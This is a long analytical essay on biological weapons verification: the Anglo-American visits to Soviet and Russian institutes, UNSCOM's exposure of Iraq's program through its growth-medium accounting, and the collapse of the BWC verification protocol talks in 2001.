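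The formal right to refuse probably also made refusals harder to interpret. In 1991, Obolensk's staff had to invent a quarantine to keep the visitors out, and the weakness of that excuse suggested that they had something to hide. After May 1993, a host could cite an agreed rule instead. If honest and dishonest hosts both use such a rule, inspectors can learn little from a refusal about which kind of host they are dealing with. Pfizer, which was not hiding a weapons program, also wanted to protect its secrets.

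### Competing priorities

Kelly considers keeping political leaders interested the biggest challenge. By the mid-1990s, the biological dispute was competing for their attention with other Russian issues that seemed more likely to be resolved, and Moscow was preoccupied with the consequences of the Soviet collapse. Kelly blames a lack of collective resolve for the end of the process, and the unanswered letter suggests that Washington was partly responsible.

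Russia's refusal to give a complete account of its program or access to its military sites was probably the decisive cause of the failure. A full account and access to even a few of those sites would have given the Western governments a reason to put up with the other difficulties. Political fatigue is a better explanation for when the process ended than for why it failed. More attention from Clinton might have produced further visits, but little in the previous four years suggests that Russia would have opened its military institutes. The institutes would also have stayed closed if Pfizer had welcomed the Russians.

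### What the process achieved

Kelly nevertheless calls the agreement a significant achievement. The results he lists come from the 1991 visits as well as those made under the joint statement. The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites inspected, gave the two governments more confidence in the rest of his account, and produced evidence of Soviet violations between 1975 and 1991. Kelly also thinks the pressure encouraged Yeltsin's admission and influenced his decision to drop a Soviet reservation to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the older treaty against using such weapons. The reservation had preserved a right to retaliate in kind. Several of the inspectors later had important roles in Iraq.

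Kelly credits the process with getting buildings and equipment at Obolensk destroyed or dismantled, but is unsure how much it contributed to the new uses of Berdsk and Omutninsk. Russia's economic collapse had left institutes short of money, so some directors would have looked for civilian customers anyway. American programs that paid former weapons scientists for peaceful research built a little more confidence, though Kelly says they rarely revealed anything about the past.

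However, the process missed many Biopreparat facilities of concern and never determined whether Russia was complying with the treaty. By 2002, Western experts disagreed on whether the Russian program was active, dormant or beyond revival. Kelly thought it "remotely possible" that Russia had truly ended it. Kelly, who had taken part in every visit, also warned that political views and other intelligence had colored the technical assessments.

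### Russia's case

Russia denies having an offensive program and says it works only on protection against biological weapons. Parts of its case are worth considering. Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violation, banned offensive work and opened civilian plants to foreign teams. Russian teams had a fair reason to ask about old American facilities, and Russia sent the last letter in the process. None of this shows that the military program ended, but a Russian official could reasonably say that the United States and Britain also gave up.

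Russia's current counter-charges concern Ukraine. In June 2026, the Russian state outlet Sputnik published *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026). In it, Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, head of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection troops, claimed that American-funded laboratories had worked on components of biological weapons. As evidence, he cited large stocks of the agents of cholera, tularemia and brucellosis at an institute in Kharkiv, and argued that Ukraine's actual health problems were rubella, diphtheria and tuberculosis.

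Rtishchev applies a version of the general purpose criterion by asking whether a peaceful purpose explains the agents. But a public health laboratory may keep cultures of diseases that are not currently spreading so that it can recognize them when they appear. To support his argument, he would need to show that the quantities exceeded what such a use requires, and Sputnik gives no figures.

A 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complaining that Washington and Kyiv had not answered Russia's questions. It also says that Ukraine denied the charge and that the United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information on a violation. According to Kommersant, Tulsi Gabbard, the departing American director of national intelligence, published material in June 2026 about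 some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Rtishchev treats her release as confirmation of his charges, but studying pathogens is lawful under the BWC, so that description alone does not support them.

### Where the dispute stands

In its annual compliance report of April 2025, apparently the latest public edition, the US State Department concluded that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program". The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program and developed it further. It complains that in its yearly declarations Russia keeps reporting "nothing new to declare" about biodefense work and has never disclosed the military sites. American and Russian officials did not discuss the matter in 2024.

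The report's most specific evidence concerns the defense ministry's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute. The Soviet military used the institute's virus center at Sergiyev Posad-6, a military settlement near the town once called Zagorsk, to turn viruses into weapons. Russia is spending millions of dollars to renovate the center, and the work continued through 2024. A defensive institute would also need new laboratories, so the construction doesn't show whether the institute is developing weapons. The department may have stronger secret evidence, but its public case is based largely on the site's history and Russia's secrecy.

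In September 2026, *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets*, an investigation by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, linked the 48th Institute to a closed research center on Lisy Island, in a reservoir northwest of Moscow. *Insula secretă din Rusia unde ar putea fi ascunse secrete despre arme*, a summary in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, gives the details. The center was founded in 2021 and belongs to the formally civilian Federal Medical-Biological Agency. Its director, Vladimir Maksimov, ran the virus center at Sergiyev Posad from 1999 to 2006 and studied Ebola and Marburg. Builders finished the new complex in the fall of 2025.

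The historian Milton Leitenberg told the investigators that military work may be growing under civilian cover, given the timing of the expansion at both centers and the appointment of former military researchers. That would resemble Biopreparat. But both centers also helped develop Russian COVID-19 vaccines, which could explain the expansion, and a country's leading Ebola experts may well have military backgrounds. Leitenberg also notes that an island is a sensible place to contain an accident.

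Ukrainian military intelligence makes much stronger claims. UNN's *A biolaboratory complex was created on an island* reports its allegations that the center experiments with dangerous viruses for the Russian armed forces and that anti-aircraft missile crews protect it. The agency also suggests that such experiments may have caused a Russian outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2026. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has published no proof of that link.

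The island center is formally civilian, so it would fall under Russia's September 1992 promise to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. American and British experts could have asked to take samples and interview Maksimov's staff. The virus center at Sergiyev Posad belongs to the military, so even in 1992 Russia agreed only to discuss visits there.

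## Why did inspectors get further in Iraq?

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect and disarm the country, leaving the nuclear part to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq, like the Soviet Union, had disguised weapons work as civilian work. UNSCOM eventually got Iraq to admit to its biological weapons program, obtained some of the program's documents, and had the main plant destroyed. But UNSCOM's work also left doubts that contributed to a serious mistake by American analysts in 2002.

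### UNSCOM's powers

Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare what it had and where. Resolution 707, passed that August, demanded a complete disclosure and immediate access to records. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (June 1995) quotes the clause that gave Iraq a reason to comply. The ban on imports from Iraq, which cut off its oil income, would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. The visitors to Russia had no comparable backing and weaker powers in every other respect.

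| | UNSCOM in Iraq | British and American visitors in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding Security Council resolutions | An invitation, then a joint statement that depended on Russian consent |
| Sites | Any site UNSCOM chose, including military ones | A few agreed non-military sites |
| Notice | Often none | Usually 24 hours or more |
| Records | A right to see them | No useful access |
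| Samples and monitoring | Samples, cameras, tags on equipment and a permanent team in Baghdad | Disputes over sampling and short visits |
| Aerial imagery | A U-2 spy plane and helicopters under UNSCOM's direction | Images from their own governments' satellites |
| Account of the past | A legal duty to disclose everything | One incomplete presentation |
| Return visits | None | A Russian condition |
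| Pressure | Trade sanctions | Diplomatic protests |

UNSCOM used these powers on a large scale. According to its *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995), UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. In six months its biological team had made more than 150 inspections or visits, over 20 of them to a single plant. The U-2 had flown 269 missions. UNSCOM expected its operations to have cost $100 million by the end of that year, not counting the staff and equipment that governments supplied.

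Even so, Iraq misled UNSCOM for four years. In August 1991 it told the first biological inspection team that it had done only limited military research at one site and had stopped in 1990. It later described this research as the work of 10 people who had written 10 papers. By its own later account, Iraq still had filled biological bombs and missile warheads in April 1991, when it declared that it had none.

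### The animal-feed plant at Al Hakam

Iraq built a remote plant called Al Hakam to make biological weapons agents, and made them there in 1989 and 1990. It claimed that the plant produced single-cell protein, microbes grown as animal feed. This was a good cover story because a real feed plant would also need large fermenters.

Al Hakam's cover story convinced at least some of the people who saw the plant. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons history, describes an internal UNSCOM inspection report from the spring of 1994 that concluded the plant could not be used to produce biological weapons, though it recommended further monitoring. The conclusion infuriated some members of the inspection team and UNSCOM's own analysts. But The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* quotes Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the Iraqi program, as telling CNN in 2003 that he had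 orders to call the plant peaceful but "the inspectors were not fooled".

A year later UNSCOM had found many things about Al Hakam that did not suit a feed plant. In April, UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that the building for animals had a costly air filtration system of the kind used with infectious material. The site's layout and security resembled those of a military site. Iraq claimed it had meant Al Hakam to be one of the world's largest plants of its kind, but it could not produce any public announcement of the project, and no foreign contractor had ever visited. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building, Iraqi officials said that page had been lost.

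Iraq said that the building's most suspicious feature, its filters, was there to stop animal diseases from spreading. Secrecy was also weaker evidence in Saddam Hussein's Iraq than it would have been elsewhere. The most damaging item on the list was a signed certificate Iraq had given the country that exported a fermenter to it. Iraq had bought the fermenter for Al Hakam, but the certificate said it would go to a different site under a different organization. A feed company would have had little reason to give a false destination.

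### Thirty-nine tons of growth medium

UNSCOM made its breakthrough by counting materials. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry reports that in the autumn of 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about the biological program and tried to draw up a material balance. This is a form of bookkeeping in which everything that came in must equal everything that went out or remains:

amount acquired = amount used + amount still in store + amount lost or destroyed

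The most revealing item was growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to identify infections, so buying it is normal. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, UNSCOM wrote to several governments in December 1994 to ask about sales to Iraq, and Israel supplied papers on 10 tons of medium from a British company. JTA's account relies on unnamed intelligence experts quoted in a newspaper. UNSCOM confirmed that governments had given it documents but didn't say which governments.

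In 1988 an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of bacterial growth medium. Iraq said this was for hospitals, but by its own figures all its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The shipment would have lasted them about 195 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

UNSCOM found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. (The Trench gives 20 tons, but 17 fits UNSCOM's totals.) Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals outside Baghdad in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the 1991 war, along with every record of its delivery and use. None had gone to regions without riots. Iraq had not tried to resupply the hospitals, although it still had tons of the same medium in storage.

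Growth medium spoils quickly once a package is open, so hospitals normally receive it in packages of a kilogram or less. Iraq's shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms and did not include the types that Iraqi hospitals used most. Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM found evidence that it had bought more large packages in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had meanwhile kept ordering its usual small amounts. Iraq produced documents to show that the ministry had received the medium, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

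Growth medium was harder to explain away than equipment, because a single cover story can account for a fermenter, its filters and its freezer. To explain 39 tons of medium, Iraq had to show who used it, when and how much, and the amounts had to add up. Each answer also gave inspectors something new to check, such as a hospital, a delivery date or the size of a drum. Iraq could have had an innocent reason to buy growth medium, even too much of it, but it was much harder to find one that also explained the packaging, the types and the disappearance of 17 tons. Inspectors were applying the general purpose criterion by testing whether the stated purpose fit the types and amounts of medium.

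The balance did not show what had happened to the missing medium. Thieves might have taken it, or Iraq might have used it for a lawful purpose that it was embarrassed to declare. In April 1995, UNSCOM therefore said it could conclude only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials and used part of them to produce weapons agents.

The method also needs at least one figure that the suspect does not control, and any similar accounting of AI developers' computing power would need one too. Iraq had bought its growth medium abroad, so foreign companies had the invoices. The Soviet Union had a large domestic microbiological industry, and its factory managers routinely falsified their output figures. Even with all of UNSCOM's rights, visitors to Biopreparat might have found no reliable figure to start from.

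### The order of events in 1995

In March 1995 Iraq submitted another declaration, in which it admitted only to minor research. UNSCOM thought the declaration so far from the evidence that it did not start verifying it. At the end of May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered to deal with the biological question in late June if UNSCOM reported that the chemical and missile questions were closed and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported the same for the nuclear question. In its June report, UNSCOM told the Security Council that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was done, but it repeated its charge about biological weapons and said that new documents from governments had strengthened it.

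UNSCOM's October report gives the dates of what followed:

- July 1: In a short oral presentation, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive program and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It denied putting them into weapons.
- August 4: Iraq handed over a written declaration, which it called full, final and complete. The denial was still in it.
- August 7: General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had been in charge of the banned weapons programs for long periods, left Baghdad. He arrived in Jordan the next day and received asylum there.
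- August 13: An Iraqi minister invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, back to Baghdad and wrote that Kamal had been hiding information from the inspectors.
- August 17: Iraq withdrew the declaration it had made 13 days earlier. It now admitted to more agents and more sites, and to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. (It later put the number of bombs at 157.)
- August 20: As Ekéus was leaving, an Iraqi general suggested that he stop at a farm that had belonged to Kamal. In a locked chicken house his team found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear program.

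Historians and inspectors disagree about what exposes a program like this. Smithson, who has also written a history of the Iraq inspections, credits the inspectors. Kelly stresses defectors, whose information he calls crucial to reaching definite conclusions, though he was writing about Russia. The dates support Smithson on the central point, because UNSCOM told the Security Council in April that Iraq had probably made weapons agents, and Iraq admitted making them five weeks before Kamal defected.

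Most of the evidence supports the view that Hussein Kamal's defection helped the inspectors. Three days before he fled, Iraq was still formally denying that it had filled any weapons, and nothing suggests that it was about to stop. But its admission of August 17 did not depend on anything Kamal had told UNSCOM, because Ekéus met him only on the way home from the visit during which Iraq made the admission. Iraq's leaders apparently assumed that Kamal would talk and decided to speak first. An insider can therefore be valuable before he talks to inspectors, provided that the government he left believes he soon will.

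The reason for the first admission is less certain. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), a report to the Security Council, attributes it to Iraq's failure to explain the growth medium. UNSCOM had an interest in believing this. Aziz said at the time that the June report was positive enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Both reasons probably mattered, since the medium left Iraq without a believable denial and the sanctions gave it a reason to want the matter settled.

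In 1998 a senior Iraqi general, Amer al-Saadi, contradicted Iraq's claim that Kamal alone had done the hiding. He said that concealment had been a political decision, named the officials who made such decisions, including himself and Aziz, and said that Kamal was not one of them.

### The mobile plants that did not exist

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM's disarmament work in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December. For almost four years afterward, nobody could check rumors about Iraqi weapons on site.

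In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had an active biological weapons program, that most parts of it were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war, and that Iraq had mobile plants for producing biological agents. Secretary of State Colin Powell described these plants to the Security Council on February 5, 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

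Nearly all the information about the mobile plants came from Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed their reports to the Defense Intelligence Agency. The CIA could not question him until 2004. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that he had made the story up, and in 2011 he publicly admitted it.

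Analysts could reasonably find Curveball's story plausible, partly because it fitted what UNSCOM had left unresolved. In its 1999 report, UNSCOM complained that Iraq's latest declaration did not mention mobile production facilities, which al-Saadi said Iraq had once considered. UNSCOM also could not account for many of the program's mobile tanks. But the declaration would have omitted mobile facilities whether or not Curveball was lying, so the omission did not confirm his story.

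After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team, searched the country for banned weapons. It found no mobile plants for producing agents and no active biological weapons program. But it was troubled to find that Iraqi scientists had worked in the 1990s on making their own growth medium to get around the sanctions, and it suspected that Iraq hoped to resume the program one day. It had no direct evidence that the scientists had used this medium to grow anthrax after 1991. Homemade medium would have weakened the accounting method, since no foreign company would have had an invoice for it.

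### How proven lies made an empty search look like concealment

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons. This violated the Security Council's requirement that they be destroyed under international supervision, and it ruined much of the evidence Iraq would later need. Iraq said the order to destroy the biological weapons had been oral, and none of its representatives could remember the exact date.

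UNSCOM had good reason to distrust such accounts. Iraq had declared that it secretly destroyed 89 missiles, but the true number was 83. It had added six to conceal that it was building its own missile engines. In 1999, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq might have destroyed only part of its biological arsenal to give the impression that it had destroyed all of it.

More accounting did not resolve this. In 1999 UNSCOM estimated that a minimum of about 2.2 tons of the four main types of medium was still missing. That was far less than the 1995 figure of 17 tons, but it depended on Iraq's estimates of how much medium it had used to make weapons, and Iraq had apparently adjusted some of its figures to make the totals match. The 1996 count of the remaining medium was also unreliable, because many containers were open or mislabeled. By then, even an honest government might have been unable to account for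 all the medium.

UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM, but the gap that UNSCOM had measured remained. UNMOVIC used the 1999 report as one of two starting points for its own list of unresolved issues, though it also went back to the archives and used newer information. In political debate, people easily came to treat growth medium that inspectors could not account for as medium that Iraq still had.

Part of the problem was that Iraq bore the burden of proof. In August 1998 it demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosure and because Iraq controlled the information. Putting the burden on Iraq was sensible for deciding whether to lift sanctions, but it was a poor guide to whether weapons existed, since a government that had destroyed both its weapons and its records would fail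 the test as surely as one still hiding weapons.

By Bayes' rule, an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence against a secret program when the country has a reputation for deceit. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a country has a program, which is odds of 4 to 1, and inspectors then find nothing. If inspectors would miss a real program 30 percent of the time, the odds fall to 1.2 to 1, and the analyst should now be about 55 percent sure. But if the analyst thinks the country hides things so well that inspectors would miss a program 90 percent of the time, the odds fall only to 3.6 to 1, or about 78 percent, and further searches will hardly help.

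That reasoning is valid up to a point, and Iraq had earned its reputation. But a search of an innocent country is always at least as likely to find nothing as a search of a guilty one, because the innocent country has no program to find. An unsuccessful search may barely reduce suspicion, but it can never be a reason to increase it. UNMOVIC's inspectors looked for the mobile plants in early 2003 and found none, which should have made American analysts at least a little less sure of Curveball.

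## Why was a verification protocol never agreed?

UNSCOM could inspect Iraq because the Security Council had imposed inspections on a defeated country. During the same decade, the parties to the BWC tried to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty, known as the Protocol, with milder checks that every government would accept on its own territory. They had a complete draft by 2001 but never adopted it.

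### Twenty-one possible measures

At their review conference in September 1991, the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), to study whether the treaty could be verified, from a scientific and technical standpoint only. The group's *Report* (1993) lists four sessions in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993 and 21 potential measures. Some can be carried out from a distance, such as reading a country's scientific publications, studying satellite images or requiring declarations. Others require inspectors on site to interview staff, examine equipment, audit records or take samples.

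VEREX found that no single measure could reliably distinguish permitted from prohibited work, but it concluded that combinations of measures would make the treaty more effective (quoted by Revill and colleagues). The experts also warned that some techniques had technical shortcomings or needed equipment that was hard to buy.

Combining verification measures helps most when a cheater would have to defeat each one in a different way. A good cover story can satisfy a declaration, an interview and a site tour, because the same people prepare all three. It is much less useful against a foreign supplier's invoices, which undermined Iraq's account of its growth medium imports.

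VEREX had no power to negotiate, so in 1994 a special conference of the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to do that. The group's instructions were to consider "possible verification measures" and draft proposals for "a legally binding instrument", according to slides from the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023), the treaty's small secretariat.

### Six years of square brackets

The Ad Hoc Group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 to negotiate what is usually called a verification protocol. Revill and colleagues point out that it was a package with four parts: definitions, better confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance, and help with the peaceful uses of biology. Many developing countries cared most about the last part. The package included something every government wanted, but combining the parts meant that a dispute over trade could hold up an agreement on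 inspections.

Diplomats put square brackets around draft wording that not everyone has accepted. A 1997 paper on declarations from the BWC Ad Hoc Group brackets the number of days a state would have to submit its first declaration, the organization that would receive it, and the word "verification" itself. Revill and colleagues counted more than 1,200 pairs of brackets in the last version of the group's shared draft, from the spring of 2001.

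In the sessions before 2001, most Western governments had stopped talking about verification and spoke instead of a lesser aim, "enhancing confidence" in compliance. The new wording described more accurately what the measures could do, but it also made it harder to justify the burden they would impose.

The parties still disagreed widely at the end of 2000, so the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, wrote a compromise himself. This "composite text", which he presented in the spring of 2001, proposed wording for every disputed passage. He hoped the parties would agree on it before their review conference that November.

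### How the composite text would have worked

The composite text would have created an international organization with a technical secretariat and an Executive Council of 51 member states. The system would have had three stages: declarations, visits and investigations.

Under the proposed protocol, each government would first have declared any offensive program it had run since 1946 and its more recent defensive work. It would then have declared its biodefense activities, its maximum-containment laboratories, and certain other sites every year. These included some high-containment laboratories, sites that did particular kinds of work with listed dangerous agents, and plants that made vaccines or met other production criteria. Most breweries, university departments and drug factories would have had nothing to report. The list of agents only helped decide who had to file a declaration. The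 general purpose criterion would still have applied, so holding an unlisted microbe for a weapon would have remained illegal.

The secretariat would then have chosen some of the declared sites at random for "transparency visits". After giving about two weeks' notice, a small team would have spent about two days checking whether the declaration seemed accurate. The host would have decided how much the visitors saw, and they could have taken samples only if the host offered. A government could also have invited a team to give technical advice.

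Another procedure would have dealt with doubts about a declaration, including a suspicion that a government had left out a site it should have listed. The governments concerned would first have exchanged letters and held a meeting. If that failed, the host could have offered a clarification visit or declined to. If it declined, the council could have taken up the matter.

An investigation would have required an accusation of a breach. In a "field investigation", inspectors would have gone to a place where people, animals or plants had been exposed to an agent in suspicious circumstances. In a "facility investigation", they would have gone to a particular site, declared or not, for up to 84 hours. Any party could have requested either kind, with supporting evidence, but a majority of the council members voting would have had to approve it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite rule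 for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop them. The composite text would have protected states better against frivolous accusations, but an accuser would have had to win a political vote before it could get the evidence it needed.

Even then, under managed access, the host could have covered displays, removed sensitive papers, logged off computers and limited the team to a random selection of rooms. It was supposed to make a reasonable effort to answer the investigators' concern in some other way. As in Russia, much would have depended on whether the host wanted to do so.

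### The American case against the text

President Clinton had called for a new inspection system for the treaty in his 1998 State of the Union address. The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, reviewed the draft protocol and rejected it. On July 25, 2001, after many delegations had spoken in favor of finishing the work, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text and that changing its wording would not make it acceptable.

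Mahley's first argument was that the system would not detect cheating. Visits to declared sites would rarely find anything conclusive, because legitimate biology is so widespread and a weapons program can look so much like it. The January 1991 visits to the Soviet Union support this argument. Fifteen experts with a defector's information spent two weeks at four institutes and found no proof. A much smaller team would have had almost no chance of proving a violation in two days at a randomly chosen site where the host decided what it saw.

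The second argument was that weak checks might be worse than none, because a country that passed them could claim international approval. The danger is real, since an internal UNSCOM report had cleared Al Hakam in 1994, a year before Iraq admitted making weapons agents there. But an uneventful visit misleads a government only if the government gives it too much weight. The United States already had the BWC's yearly declarations, which nobody checks, and did not treat them as proof of innocence. American intelligence agencies would also have kept watching after a clean visit. The risk was greater for smaller countries, which would have relied more on what the new organization told them.

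Mahley's third argument was that the Protocol would endanger secrets. American drug and biotechnology companies feared that visitors would steal commercial information, and the Russian visits to Pfizer had strengthened that fear. Revill and colleagues cite Nikita Smidovich, a former UNSCOM inspector, on why the chemical industry had been easier to persuade. He attributed chemical companies' acceptance of their own treaty to some "historical guilt" about their part in chemical weapons, whereas the drug companies felt none and never accepted proposals for intrusive inspections.

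The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether a terrorist could do it. Officials said both projects were defensive. They probably were, but a foreign inspector who found a bomblet in a government laboratory would have had good reason to doubt it. An attacker could also use a list of which threats a country has studied and which it cannot yet defend against. The concern about biodefense was therefore stronger than the one about business secrets, but the same projects were also a reason other governments might want a way to ask what American laboratories were doing.

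### What supporters thought the Protocol was for

Supporters of the text replied that the United States was judging it by a standard nobody had set. In August 2001, the British scholars Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims published *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, which called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. The paper argued that declarations, visits and investigations would together build a picture of each country over the years, and that the text gave hosts enough control to protect confidential information. Pearson had experience protecting such secrets as a former director of Porton Down, Britain's biodefense establishment.

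On this view, the Protocol would have raised the cost of cheating and given governments a recognized way to pursue a suspicion. A hypothetical example shows how random visits might do the first of these. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, ten of which hide weapons work, and the secretariat visits seven sites a year. The chance that none of the ten gets a visit in the first year is:

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) × (85/95) × (84/94) ≈ 0.47

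The chance that at least one of them gets a visit would therefore be about 53 percent. If the secretariat made a fresh draw of seven names from the full list each year, the chance would rise to about 98 percent over five years.

A visit might uncover nothing, because two weeks' notice is long enough to clean a laboratory. But since the managers could not know which sites would be visited, they would need a convincing cover story, rehearsed staff and a plan for moving evidence at all ten sites. Interrupting work for visitors would also slow it down. The Soviet Union could manage this, but a smaller country with a few dozen trained people might find it much harder.

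A way to investigate suspicions was probably the more valuable part of the protocol. When the United States accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk, only the Security Council could order an investigation, and Moscow had a veto there. No country would have had a veto in the Executive Council. Supporters could also point out that the possibility of an investigation makes it riskier to put a program in one large, easily recognized plant.

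The American assessment of what the visits could detect was sound, but it did not follow that the protocol should be rejected. If a system of checks is weak, a government can try to strengthen it or decide that its modest benefits outweigh its modest drawbacks. Mahley ruled out both options. Strengthening the text would also have conflicted with the administration's third argument, because longer visits with more sampling would have exposed more secrets. American negotiators had earlier argued for limits on visits, partly to satisfy industry, so they had helped create the weakness that their government later cited as a reason to reject the protocol.

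### The other governments' objections

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so American support would not have been enough. On May 4, 2001, more than two months before Mahley spoke, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka issued a joint statement asking the group to return to its own bracketed draft. Doing so would have reopened the questions Tóth had tried to settle.

Many of the disputed questions were about trade. Article X of the BWC promises the parties the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, while Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Since 1985, the Australia Group, a group of mostly Western exporting countries, has coordinated its members' export licenses for chemical and, later, biological goods. Iran and several other developing countries objected that the group was denying fermenters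 and cultures to countries that had signed the same treaty. They argued that a state that accepted inspections should no longer face such restrictions. The exporters replied that Article III obliged them to judge each sale for themselves.

Both sides had a case. A country that opens its laboratories to inspectors can fairly ask for something in return, but the proposed inspections were much too weak to justify dropping export controls. An exporter could not have learned from a two-day visit whether a fermenter was safe to sell. Tóth offered a committee on cooperation and left national export controls in place, which satisfied neither side completely.

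Russia's main demand was that the Protocol define terms such as "biological weapon" and set threshold quantities of agents, above which a state would have to justify its stock. Russian diplomats argued that inspectors could not judge a violation without objective criteria, a reasonable point since the treaty sets no quantities. Most Western delegations feared that a government could keep a small amount of anthrax for a weapon, stay below the threshold and claim to be within the law. They also thought that new definitions would narrow Article I. Russia's refusal to account for the Soviet program made its negotiating partners suspicious of any proposal that might make small stocks look legitimate.

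Revill and colleagues write that other major powers shared some of the American concerns, and that few delegations can have been surprised by them. Western allies nevertheless expressed disappointment when the United States rejected the protocol, and some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, criticized the decision much more harshly. This criticism carried little risk for them. After the American rejection, China, Iran and Russia never had to show whether they would have accepted the protocol.

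The United States was therefore responsible for ending the negotiations, but we cannot know whether it prevented an agreement. With a few more months and American help, Tóth might have won over the seven states by changing the passages on trade. It is just as possible that one of them would have blocked the text at the review conference.

### Would the Protocol have caught Biopreparat?

In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to ban germ weapons only because the ban had no inspections, so it would presumably have refused the Protocol too. We can still ask what would have happened if it had joined and the composite text had been in force from the late 1970s.

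Under a verification protocol, Moscow would have had to declare Obolensk and Koltsovo, because both had high-containment laboratories and worked with some of the most dangerous agents known. It would also have had to declare the army's institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk if it claimed that they did defensive work. Declaring the army's institutes would have been an advance on the trilateral process, which never got foreigners into a military site.

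If the Soviet government had declared these sites under their cover stories, inspectors on transparency visits would probably have found nothing conclusive. They would have had no right to enter the plague laboratories or the explosive chamber, and without Pasechnik's information they would not have known to ask about them. Some plants kept ready for wartime production might not have been declared, because in peacetime they made ordinary goods that did not meet the criteria.

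Leaving a site off its declaration would have weakened the Soviet government's position, because an undeclared high-containment laboratory would have been a violation whatever its purpose. American satellites could show that a laboratory existed, though not what it was for, and an émigré could often say that its staff worked with plague. A duty to declare may be most useful because it gives inspectors a question of fact to settle, such as whether a laboratory of a certain kind stands at a certain address. That is much easier than deciding why someone built it.

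The 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak would have been the best opportunity. The United States could have asked the council for a field investigation, but it would have needed to persuade other governments with evidence that was partly secret and partly secondhand, at a time when some Western scientists found the story of contaminated meat plausible. The Soviet Union would have lobbied hard against the request. If the council had approved it, investigators could have mapped the victims in 1980, more than a decade before Meselson's team did. Witnesses' memories would have been fresher, and investigators could perhaps have obtained the hospital records, if the KGB had not already taken them.

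Such an investigation could have proved that the spores came from a military compound and that the Soviet government was lying about it. It would not have revealed Biopreparat, whose institutes were elsewhere and had a different cover story. The Protocol would probably have exposed one part of the Soviet program about a decade earlier and made the rest harder to hide. Outsiders would still have needed someone like Pasechnik to tell them what the civilian institutes were for.

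### Two decades without talks on verification

The Ad Hoc Group's last session ended in August 2001 without agreement on a report of its proceedings. The parties' review conference opened that November, a few weeks after someone had mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and senators. In his speech there, the American under secretary of state John Bolton accused Iraq, North Korea and other countries by name of pursuing germ weapons. On the last day, December 7, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Most other delegations had not expected this and would not accept it, and the conference suspended itself for a year to avoid complete failure.

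Trevor Findlay, who directed VERTIC, a British organization that promotes verification, blamed the United States. In the introduction to VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*, he wrote that it had "sabotaged negotiations" and then campaigned during 2002 against attempts to start meaningful new ones. He was right about the American conduct, but he left out how much the other governments still disagreed about.

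When the conference resumed in November 2002, it agreed only on yearly meetings to discuss topics such as national laws, the security of dangerous cultures, disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists. Several of these topics came from proposals the United States had offered in place of the Protocol. The meetings could promote "common understanding" but had no mandate to negotiate, and later review conferences renewed the arrangement with changes. Governments passed laws and improved laboratory security during these years, but they did not discuss how to tell whether another government was cheating.

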